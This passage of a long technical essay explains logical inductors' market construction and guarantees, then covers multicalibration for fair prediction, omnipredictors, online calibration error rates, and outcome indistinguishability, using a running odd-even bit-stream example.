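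The first part sets prices against a single trader whose strategy for the day is known. If the trader deals in only one sentence, the intermediate value theorem is enough, as in defensive forecasting. With several sentences, the number of shares it buys of one may depend on the prices of the others, so the prices have to be found together. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts them:

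new price = old price + number of shares the trader buys at the old prices,

cut off at 0 and 1. They admit that adding a price to a quantity is odd, but the rule is continuous and always turns a list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged.

If the trader buys a sentence at such a fixed point, the price must already be 1, because otherwise the adjustment would push it up. If the trader sells, the price must already be 0. As with a single sentence, neither trade can make a profit.

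For example, let a be the price of a sentence A and b the price of "not A". One trader buys 1 − a − b shares of each, because exactly one of the two must be true. Another thinks A has a 70% chance and buys 0.7 − a shares of A. If their orders are added together, the only fixed point is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. Both traders are needed to determine these prices, because the first has no view on which sentence is true and the second doesn't trade "not A".

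The program approximates the fixed point, because Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding it and the exact prices may be irrational. Since the strategy is continuous, there are rational prices near the fixed point at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. The program goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one that meets this bound. It can check each list in finite time, since the trader deals in finitely many sentences and only their truth values matter. The trader's gains over all days then total at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it does not exploit the market.

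### Capping losses and combining all traders

The second part of the program limits how much a trader can lose. Given a budget b, it scales down each day's trade so that the trader's value cannot fall below −b in any plausible world. If the trader's unscaled trades have already brought its value down to −b in some world that was plausible at the time, the program blocks all further trades. The trades of a trader that never comes close to losing b are unchanged. Since an exploiting trader's losses are bounded, a large enough budget leaves it unaffected.

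The construction uses proofs only here and in traders that run the theorem prover themselves. Once a sentence is on the list, a trader that keeps selling it below 1 loses money in every plausible world and uses up its budget, while a buyer does not.

The third part combines all efficient traders into one. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treats a program that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit as making no trade that day. Nobody can tell in advance which budget a trader needs, so the combined trader includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has its trades multiplied by 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Each active trader still has infinitely many copies, but above a certain size, a budget does not yet restrict the trader,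 so the weights of all the copies with larger budgets can be added up in one step.

With these weights, the copies together can lose at most 2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and that copy's gains, even after multiplication by a tiny weight, would eventually outgrow the 2 that the others can lose. The combined trader would then also exploit the market. But each day the program computes the combined strategy and chooses prices that keep the combined trader from ever gaining more than 1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

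### Calibration with and without timely feedback

The theorems about calibration concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. A program must be able to write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, although proving or refuting it may take far longer. The theorems compare Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, with tₙ, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

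The judge may give day n any weight wₙ between 0 and 1, computed from the prices so far by the kind of formula a trader uses. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the test never runs out of cases. The average error after n days is then

Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n.

For every such weighting, Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. As in defensive forecasting, the judge tests calibration with a continuous weight that is positive only for prices in some narrow range, say between 0.79 and 0.81. If the frequency of true sentences on days with prices in that range converges, its limit is also in that range. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

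This is weaker than ordinary calibration, as an example in the 2016 paper shows. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Within a block they are all true or all false, depending on whether a particular digit of π is even. The digits are too remote to compute in time, so the sensible price is 0.5 throughout. If the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block turns out false, at least 90% of the first 11,111 are false. The share of true sentences can therefore keep swinging forever, even when a forecaster reasonably prices them all at 0.5.

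The average error converges to zero if the judge waits for feedback. Suppose he gives weight only to days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, and a program can settle the sentence from day f(k) in time roughly proportional to f(k+1). The days may be as far apart as necessary, provided that f(k) can be computed in time polynomial in f(k). Then Bₙ goes to zero for every allowed weighting. The forecaster has time to learn the result of each test case before the next one, as in defensive forecasting.

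Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied such late feedback as a problem in its own right. Their forecaster predicts the results of computations that are too large to run and learns from smaller ones. The delay before each result arrives has no upper limit, and they mostly assume the outcomes are random. They show that consistency, a standard goal in online learning, is impossible in general, and that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. Regret measures how much worse a forecaster does than its best rival in hindsight.

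For example, at the end of a long true block, a rival who always says 100% has an average squared error of at most about 0.1, while a forecaster who says 50% has 0.25. The rival made one lucky guess, but a score that counts all 1,000 sentences separately treats it as 1,000 successes. The three researchers therefore compare forecasters only on sparse subsequences of independent predictions. Their algorithm does this and converges to the best possible predictions, but their bounds on how long it takes are very weak.

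### Learning the right frequency

The calibration theorems are about averages, so prices that are too high on some days could offset prices that are too low on others. For sentences that look random, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the daily price itself converges. Suppose the frequency of true sentences converges to the same number p under every allowed weighting, so no efficient test can pick out a group that is true more or less often than the rest. Then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. For instance, if nobody can efficiently predict very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10%.

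A second version of the theorem requires the condition to hold only for patient weightings, which give a bounded total weight to the days between n and some later day f(n). The bound prevents a judge from counting the same lucky guess many times. The price in the block example goes to 0.5 under this version. The frequency may also change from day to day, as long as an efficient formula gives its value from the date and the prices.

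The proof of the first version constructs a trader. Suppose Pₙ(φₙ) falls below p − ε infinitely often for some small ε > 0. The trader buys when this happens. If the price were too high instead, the trader would sell.

1. On day n the trader works out its allowance, which is 1 minus the number of shares it holds in sentences that may still be open. Checking whether the list has settled a sentence could take too long, so it runs each check for at most n steps and treats the sentence as open until a check succeeds.
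2. It buys its full allowance of φₙ if the price is p − ε or lower, and nothing if the price is p − ε/2 or higher. In between, the amount varies continuously.

The trader buys an infinite number of shares in total. If the total were finite, there would be a day after which it bought less than half a share in all. Its earlier shares would all eventually be settled, leaving it an allowance of more than half a share. The next time the price fell below p − ε, it would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction.

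The numbers of shares it buys therefore form an allowed weighting with an infinite total. By assumption, the fraction of these shares that pay out converges to p, so it eventually stays at or above p − ε/4. The trader never pays more than p − ε/2 for a share, and at most one share in total is open at any time, so after buying N shares, for large enough N, its profit is at least εN/4 − 1 in every plausible world. This profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market, which the criterion forbids.

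The same trader exploits a constant price of 0.5 on the odd-even stream. Logical inductors can handle such a stream because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the sentences need not be about mathematics and could describe the bits of a webcam image. Suppose a program generates the stream, so the deductive process can announce the bits, and suppose efficient traders can detect no pattern except the difference between odd and even days. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, a trader that looks only at odd days buys a full share at 0.6 or less and nothing at 0.7 or more.

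Suppose each bit appears on the list the next day. The trader buys a share at 0.5 every odd day and makes an average profit of 0.3 per share. It may lose at first, but as the frequency approaches 0.8 its gains outgrow any early loss, so its value is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 0.8 on odd days and, by the same reasoning, 0.2 on even days.

The trader still wins if the bits arrive late, though it may take a very long time. If the list reveals the bit for day n only on day 2ⁿ, the trader buys on days 1, 3, 9 and 513, and makes its fifth purchase on day 2⁵¹³ + 1, a number with 155 digits. The proof still works with such gaps because the criterion sets no deadline for a profit.

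If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, the frequency of true sentences is 1 under any weighting, so Pₙ(φₙ) goes to 1 however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this general claim. The price of "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" will still be close to 1 on day n for all large n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. The 2016 paper compares this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could reasonably begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

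### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, although these laws are not part of the criterion. The first step in proving this is to show that the price of each sentence converges. If the price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy a share whenever it was low and sell whenever it was high, profiting on every swing. The trader must not hold more than one share at a time. If it bought 10 shares in one swing, 100 in the next and 1,000 after that, its possible losses would be unlimited, and it would not count as exploiting the market.

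The limiting prices are coherent if every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the prices of φ and ψ whenever the two cannot both be true. If any of these conditions fails, some trader can earn a steady income. For example, if "φ or ψ" is priced ε below that sum, the trader can buy one share of it and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. The values of the three shares cancel in every plausible world, so the trader makes a profit of ε a day.

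These arguments apply only to prices in the limit, but another theorem constrains prices before the limit. Suppose a program can efficiently write down groups of sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group is true. The prices in the nth group on day n then add up to nearly 1 for large n, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true. The theorem extends to other linear relations. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices add up to nearly 3.

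A logical inductor can become almost sure of every case of a general statement without becoming sure of the statement itself. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. But Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Some philosophers and logicians have wanted confidence in a generalisation to approach certainty as more of its instances are confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues give up this requirement because no computable method can meet it and also be coherent in the limit.

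### Prices about prices

A program computes the prices, so mathematical sentences can refer to them. Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential sentences lets us write one for each day n that means, in effect, "on day n the price of this sentence is below 0.5". The sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5, which is the rule Dawid used against deterministic forecasters.

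Continuity again solves the problem, and the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.5. If the sentences use 0.8 instead of 0.5, the price converges to 0.8, and the frequency of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. The price is then just below 0.8 on about 80% of days and at or above it on the rest. Its distance from 0.8 is too small for any efficient trader to profit from predicting which side it will be on.

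Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor assigns accurate prices to ordinary statements about its own current prices. For large n, if the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, then the price that day of "φₙ has a price between 0.6 and 0.7 today" is close to 1.

To make statements about future prices, *Logical Induction* defines the expected value of an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, it is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. Today's price of φₙ is then close to today's expected value of its price on a later day f(n). A logical inductor will therefore not keep pricing sentences at 0.3 when its expected value for their later price is 0.6.

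The self-trust theorem goes further. Let Lₙ be 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be above p, and 0 if it will be p or less, with a continuous transition just above p that shrinks as n grows. Then, with an error that goes to zero,

expected value of (tₙ × Lₙ) ≥ p × expected value of Lₙ.

Roughly, the probability of φₙ, given that its later price will be above 95%, is at least 95%, even if today's price is low.

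The transition has to be continuous because of self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is certainly false, and a forecaster who deferred to the price would be wrong. The theorem would require this mistake if the cutoff were sharp, whereas a continuous transition lets the forecaster defer to its later prices on ordinary questions and still recognise that they fail on φₙ.

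### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their program for practical use, and in their 2016 paper they call its runtime "abysmal". The traders have to run in polynomial time, but the program that sets the prices does not. It simulates more and more traders and searches through lists of prices by brute force. Its running time is not well defined until someone fixes the order in which it tries traders and prices.

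No logical inductor has a computable general bound on how fast its prices converge. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin ε and compute a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems when the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, so the supposed program cannot exist.

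The program may still perform well on particular kinds of sentences, but the theorems do not guarantee it. They guarantee that the price of φₙ is nearly right on day n for all n beyond some point, but give no indication of where that point is. So they do not guarantee an accurate probability for Goldbach's conjecture today, and a user has no way to make the program concentrate on that question.

The same construction with linear-time instead of polynomial-time traders gives a market that detects fewer patterns but takes less computation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow domain, using only constant-time and linear-time traders, and finding approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent. They leave open whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

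## Multicalibration: accuracy within every subgroup a learner can identify

No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, but there is no known bound on how long its prices take to become accurate. Multicalibration uses a narrower set of tests and has explicit bounds on the data and computing time it needs. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, a fairness paper presented at a conference in 2018. They work in the batch setting, where the learner has a sample of people whose outcomes are known.

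### The fairness problem

Suppose a bank predicts whether each applicant will repay a mortgage, and the members of some community repay less often than other applicants. A learning algorithm trained to maximize profit may concentrate on other applicants and give everyone in this community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated within the community. But the bank then turns down members who are likely to repay, because they get the same score as those who aren't. Even if half of the community is certain to repay and the other half is certain not to, a score of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

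The bank cannot avoid this by being accurate on every possible subset of applicants, because that would require nearly perfect predictions for each person. If an auditor waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who repaid more often than predicted, the learner may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only on sets that a bounded computation could pick out in advance from the applicants' data, such as all sets defined by four attributes or by a small decision tree. The sets may overlap, and they need not involve race, gender or any other protected attribute.

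Some other fairness criteria compare predictions among people who turned out to have the same outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to these criteria with a hypothetical ten-day forecast for two cities. The forecast gives an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's sunny days. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones beforehand, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

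Multicalibration doesn't necessarily remove all discrimination. If past discrimination has lowered a community's salaries, accurate predictions of loan repayment will reflect that. And if the data contain only each applicant's community, no algorithm can identify the applicants who deserve a better score.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let xᵢ be the prediction for person i, pᵢ the true probability, and C the class of groups. A predictor is multiaccurate up to α if, for every group S in C,

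|average of (xᵢ − pᵢ) over S| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated up to α if the same holds at every score v within the group:

|v − average of pᵢ over the members of S with xᵢ = v| ≤ α.

The definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because a learner cannot check scores that hardly anyone receives. The true probabilities are not observable, but in a large group their average is close to the frequency of the outcome.

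If everyone's true probability is 50%, a predictor that assigns 100% to half of each group and 0% to the other half is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. The defensive forecaster that repeated the previous bit of the same parity had this fault.

Later work often measures the violation with a single number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error of a predictor p as

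the maximum over groups g of Σᵥ |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|,

where X is the context, Y is the outcome, g(X) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and 1{p(X) = v} is 1 when the prediction is v and 0 otherwise. On the odd-even stream, a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.15 if the groups are the odd and the even days, because each group contains half of the days and is off by 0.3. If the only group is the whole population, the error is zero.

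### Audit and correct

The learning algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the predictions are wrong, and corrects them:

1. Predict 0.5 for everyone, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into score levels of width λ.
2. For each group S and each level, take the members of S whose current prediction lies in that level. Skip them if they make up less than a fraction αλ of S.
3. Compare their average prediction with the frequency of the outcome among them. If the gap is larger than about α, add the gap to each of their predictions, cutting off at 0 and 1.
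4. Repeat until no such gap remains, then replace all the predictions in each level by their average.

A correction for one group can spoil the predictions for another that overlaps it, so it is not obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof follows the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. Suppose the people in step 3 make up a share β of the population and their true probabilities exceed their predictions by δ on average. Adding δ to a person's prediction lowers the squared distance by

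(pᵢ − xᵢ)² − (pᵢ − xᵢ − δ)² = 2δ(pᵢ − xᵢ) − δ².

Since pᵢ − xᵢ averages δ, the average fall is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Over the whole population the fall is βδ², and cutting the predictions off at 0 and 1 can only increase this fall.

A prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so the mean squared distance starts at 0.25 or less. Each correction lowers it by at least βα², so there are at most 1/(4α²β) corrections. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, the people in step 3 make up at least αλγ of it, and the bound becomes 1/(4α³λγ). With α, λ and γ all equal to 0.1, there are at most 25,000 corrections. Multiaccuracy needs at most 1/(4α²γ), or 250, because the algorithm can then correct whole groups at once. These bounds assume the averages are exact. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for estimation error and get the same formulas up to a constant factor.

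On the odd-even stream, the initial prediction of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. The audit detects that this prediction is 0.3 too low on odd days, which are half of all days. Raising it to 0.8 on those days lowers the expected squared error by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, to 0.205. Lowering the prediction for even days to 0.2 reduces the error by another 0.045, to 0.16. The algorithm then stops. The remaining 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of the bit given the parity, and no predictor that uses only the parity can reduce it.

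When the algorithm reuses one finite sample, its earlier corrections affect which people the audit examines next, so after many rounds it may be correcting chance patterns in the sample. Drawing a fresh sample for each correction would avoid this but use far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead let the algorithm see the sample only through a filter. The algorithm submits its current average for a set of people and gets a number back only if that average is clearly wrong. The filter also adds noise to its answers so that no single person's data can affect them much. This property, called differential privacy, guarantees that the corrections carry over to new cases.

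The finished predictor is a list of corrections. To score a new person, it goes through the list and applies each correction whose group includes her and whose range contains her current score. Its size depends on the number of corrections and on how hard it is to decide membership in one group, but not on the number of groups in the class or how complicated the true probabilities are.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. The learner can take any existing predictor, such as a neural network, and add to the class of groups the sets of people who receive similar scores from it. The new predictor's mean squared distance from the true probabilities then exceeds the old one's by at most about 6α. The proof also shows that if multicalibration changes the old predictions a lot, the new ones are more accurate.

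Developers may not always need the separate correction step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which, on some benchmarks, models trained for ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models corrected after training with held-out data.

### Why auditing is hard

The algorithm checks every group in the class. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four of them, and far more defined by small decision trees. A faster method has to find a group for which the predictions are wrong without checking them all.

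This search is a form of weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. Each group in the class corresponds to a function that equals 1 for members and −1 for everyone else. If any of these functions has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner must return a function whose correlation with them is above a smaller threshold τ. The returned function need not correspond to a group in the class. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any group explains the labels well, and "weak" means that a slight correlation is enough.

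To audit one score level with such a learner, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first make sure that the level is calibrated overall, then label each person in it with half of their prediction error and everyone else with 0. If the predictions are too high for some group at this level, membership in that group correlates with the labels. If they are too low, the same holds with the signs reversed. The learner then returns a function h that also correlates with the errors. The algorithm subtracts a small multiple of h from each prediction in the level. This lowers the squared error, which is enough to bound the number of corrections.

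The reduction also works in the other direction: a fast algorithm for multicalibration can solve a weak agnostic learning problem. Treat the labels as outcomes and learn a predictor, with scores from −1 to 1, that is multicalibrated on the class and on the whole population. If the average label is clearly positive or negative, a constant function already correlates with the labels. Otherwise, a group that correlates with the labels must have an average label well away from zero. A predictor calibrated within this group must give many of the group's members scores away from zero. Since the predictor is also calibrated on the whole population, people with positive scores have positive labels on average and people with negative scores have negative ones, so the sign of the score correlates with the labels, as weak agnostic learning requires.

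So multicalibration on a class is as hard as weak agnostic learning on it, up to polynomial factors (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ignore very small groups here). Under cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general algorithm must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups, so it can't do much better than searching through the class. A fast search may still exist for particular classes.

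*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that measuring the error of a finished predictor can be harder than learning a good one. Okoroafor assumes that the learner has a fast routine for finding the group that best fits a weighted set of examples. The multicalibration error adds up a single group's violations over all score levels, and the predictions may be too high at some levels and too low at others. So to find the worst group for a predictor with m scores, the direct method calls the routine once for each of the 2^m combinations of too high and too low. Okoroafor proves that for some classes no efficient algorithm can approximate the error closely, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP.

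A regulator checking someone else's predictor can use a stricter measure called swap multicalibration, which allows a different group at each score level. The regulator can then search each level separately, using 2m calls in total. If the swap error is small, the ordinary error is small too, but a predictor with a large swap error might still be multicalibrated in the ordinary sense.

### Pseudorandomness

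The multiaccuracy version of the algorithm is older than its use in fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit it to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who published it in 2009 in work on pseudorandomness, the study of simple objects that efficient tests cannot distinguish from random or very complicated ones. The true probabilities pᵢ may be too complicated for any small program to compute, but the predictor is only a short list of corrections. The two have nearly the same average on every group in the class, so a test that compares these averages cannot tell them apart. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan used this idea to show that for every high-entropy distribution (one that is spread over very many possibilities), there is a distribution of the same entropy that an efficient program can sample and that small circuits cannot distinguish from the original.

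*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lee and colleagues, 2023) connects multicalibration to several other results of this type, including one about graphs. Here each "person" is a pair of points in a large network, and the outcome is whether a link joins them. Each group consists of all pairs with one point in a set A and the other in a set B, so a multiaccurate predictor gives nearly the right number of links between any two large sets. Graph theorists have known since the 1970s that simple predictors of this kind exist. Their regularity lemmas divide the points into a limited number of blocks and approximate the network by the density of links between each pair of blocks.

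Dwork and colleagues also draw on leakage simulation, in which cryptographers replace information leaked about a secret with a simple imitation that no efficient observer can recognise as fake. Multicalibration is also connected to hardcore lemmas, which state that if every small circuit makes many mistakes on a function, there is a fixed set of inputs on which no small circuit can predict the function much better than a coin toss. A multicalibrated predictor has a similar property at every score. For example, among the people with a score of 30%, no sizeable group in the class has an outcome frequency far from 30%.

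### One predictor for many decisions

This property makes a multicalibrated predictor useful to people who weigh mistakes differently. Suppose two users of the odd-even stream must decide each day whether to prepare for a 1. The first loses 1 point for every mistake, so she prepares when the predicted probability of a 1 is above 50%. The second loses 9 points if he is unprepared for a 1 and 1 point if he prepares and a 0 occurs, so he prepares when the probability is above 10%. With predictions of 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, she prepares only on odd days and loses an average of 0.2 points a day, while he prepares every day and loses 0.5. If he followed a rule trained only on her losses, he would prepare only on odd days and lose 1.0.

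*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the term "omnipredictor" for a single predictor that works for many loss functions. For each loss function, the user chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the predicted probability. These actions must do nearly as well as the best rule for that loss in a given class C. A predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to C achieves this for every loss that is convex in the action and does not change too steeply with it. The rules in C may return any number, so multicalibration here uses them to weight individuals rather than to sort them into groups.

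The argument takes one score at a time. Consider all cases with a score of 30% and any rule c in the class:

1. Multicalibration implies that c is almost uncorrelated with the outcome among these cases, so its average action is nearly the same whether the outcome is 0 or 1.
2. Because the loss is convex, replacing c's actions by their average for each outcome cannot increase the expected loss.
3. Because the two averages are nearly equal and the loss is not too steep, replacing both by a single action costs very little.

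So c does hardly better on these cases than some constant action. The outcome occurs in about 30% of them, so the best constant action is the one the user computed from the score. She therefore loses almost nothing by relying on the score instead of c.

Multicalibration is a stronger condition than omniprediction requires. Okoroafor reports that learners can find omnipredictors from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, whereas multicalibration requires about 1/ε³.

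### How much data and how many days

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration with error ε in the batch setting requires about 1/ε³ samples, and that this many suffice, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε², because a learner can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. For an error of 1%, multicalibration needs roughly a million samples and ordinary calibration ten thousand, ignoring constants. The original multicalibration algorithm's guarantee translates to about 1/ε⁷ on the same scale, or 100 trillion samples. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is enough for multicalibration too, since the learner can estimate an average for each combination of groups.

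Those 1/ε³ results allow the learner to go through every group. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that instead uses only a fast search routine and needs about d/ε³ samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of people that its groups can split in every possible way. Without limits on computing time, about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples suffice. For large d, he proves that every learner restricted to a reasonable number of searches needs these extra samples.

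In the online setting, where the forecaster again draws his forecasts at random, the multicalibration error after T days is

the maximum over groups g of Σᵥ |Σ g(xₜ)(yₜ − v)|, where the inner sum covers the days with forecast v.

Checking rules had already led to guarantees of this kind, but recent work studies how fast the error grows with the number of days, T. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gets the rate T^(2/3) from a simple calculation. As in Foster and Vohra's minimax proof, suppose the forecaster knows each day's true probability and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding contributes an error of at most about T/m. If the forecaster uses each value on T/m days, chance moves the number of ones on those days by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over all m values. The two errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), where each is about T^(2/3). After a million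 days the total is about 10,000, an average of 1% per day.

For ordinary calibration, the forecaster can slightly reduce calibration error by deviating from the true probability so that errors at the same forecast value cancel. Yuval Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that this improves on the T^(2/3) rate, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) gives an improvement of more than 0.00372 in the exponent.

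Multicalibration can rule out such deviations with only three groups. In the proof, the context is the true probability, which cycles over a grid between 1/4 and 3/4. The first group contains the days on which the forecast is clearly above the context, the second those on which it is clearly below, and the third those on which it is close. If the forecaster often deviates, his errors in one of the first two groups accumulate in the same direction. If he stays close to the truth, he cannot cancel the chance errors in the third. Either way, his total error is at least of order T^(2/3).

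These groups depend on the forecast. If groups instead depend only on the context and their number is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, for example one for odd days and one for even days. The error then grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration. But with about log³ T context-only groups, an error of order T^(2/3) is again unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. The best rate is unknown when the number of groups grows more slowly than log³ T.

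The table shows the growth of the total error in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Requirement | Best known algorithm | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| Calibration | T^0.66295 | T^0.54389 |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of context-only groups | same as calibration | same as calibration |
| Multicalibration, about log³ T context-only groups | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
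| Multicalibration, three groups that may depend on the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

Smooth calibration, which the kernel version of defensive forecasting achieves, is easier because the test cannot separate very close forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on its √T rate against every adversary.

Many sequences are easier than the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that starts with a coarse list of forecasts and refines it only where it has used the same forecast many times. An interval of width w splits after about 1/w² uses, when the rounding error overtakes the error due to chance. If the outcomes are independent with one fixed probability, the algorithm's ordinary calibration error grows only as √T, and if that probability changes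 J − 1 times, the error grows as √(JT). With groups, the probability may even change every day while adding little error, provided that the context predicts the change and the groups can express it. On the odd-even stream with parity groups, the algorithm's error is therefore also about √T, or 1,000 instead of 10,000 after a million days.

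## Outcome indistinguishability: predictions that pass for the truth

A multicalibrated score of 30% describes groups of people, but a patient with a 30% chance of surviving five years wants to know what the number means for her, and her outcome can be observed only once. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from this problem.

### The probability of something that happens once

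One traditional answer treats the patient as an example of a type. If the hospital records only her age and the shape of her tumour, many earlier patients match her, and 30% can mean the share of them who survived. But no earlier patient matches her once the hospital also records her whole genome, so there is no share to calculate.

Another answer assumes that each person has a true probability, and that Nature, the process that produces the outcomes, draws each person's outcome from it. But we see only one outcome per person, so we can't tell from the data whether outcomes are random or all determined in advance, in which case every true probability is 0 or 1.

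Dwork and colleagues leave this question open. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can predict much better than chance which half a patient belongs to. A prediction of 50% is then wrong for every patient. But if a fair coin toss decided each patient's outcome instead, no observer with limited computing power would notice the change, so for such an observer 50% is as good as a prediction can be.

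### The distinguishing game

A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a case together with an outcome and either accepts or rejects. The case i always comes from the real population. Its outcome is either the real one, oᵢ, or a simulated one, õᵢ, which is 1 with the predicted probability p̃ᵢ. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable up to ε for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class satisfies

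|Pr[A accepts (i, oᵢ)] − Pr[A accepts (i, õᵢ)]| ≤ ε.

The left side is called the distinguisher's advantage.

On the odd-even stream, a simple distinguisher accepts when the bit fits the parity, that is, when it is 1 on an odd day or 0 on an even day. It accepts 80% of real outcomes. How many simulated outcomes it accepts depends on the predictor:

| Prediction on odd days | Prediction on even days | Simulated outcomes accepted | Advantage |
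|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |

The last row shows how distinguishers differ from the tests of the forecasting literature. A forecaster wants to pass a calibration test as surely as possible, whereas a predictor only needs a distinguisher to accept its simulated outcomes as often as it accepts Nature's. For instance, a distinguisher may compare the frequency of the outcome in two groups and reject more often the further apart the frequencies are. If the real frequencies are far apart, the distinguisher will reject the real outcomes more often, and the simulated outcomes must be rejected just as often.

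A little algebra turns every distinguisher into a weighting. Write A(i, 1) = 1 if A accepts case i with outcome 1, and A(i, 1) = 0 if not, and define A(i, 0) in the same way. If the outcome is 1 with probability p, then A accepts with probability p·A(i, 1) + (1 − p)·A(i, 0). Subtracting this expression for the prediction p̃ᵢ from the one for the true probability pᵢ gives

advantage = |average of (pᵢ − p̃ᵢ)(A(i, 1) − A(i, 0))|.

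The distinguisher therefore multiplies each error by 1, 0 or −1 and averages the results. The parity distinguisher uses weight 1 on odd days and −1 on even days. These weights match the trades of the bettor who bought a share at 0.5 on every odd day and sold one on every even day, and whose average profit was also 0.3.

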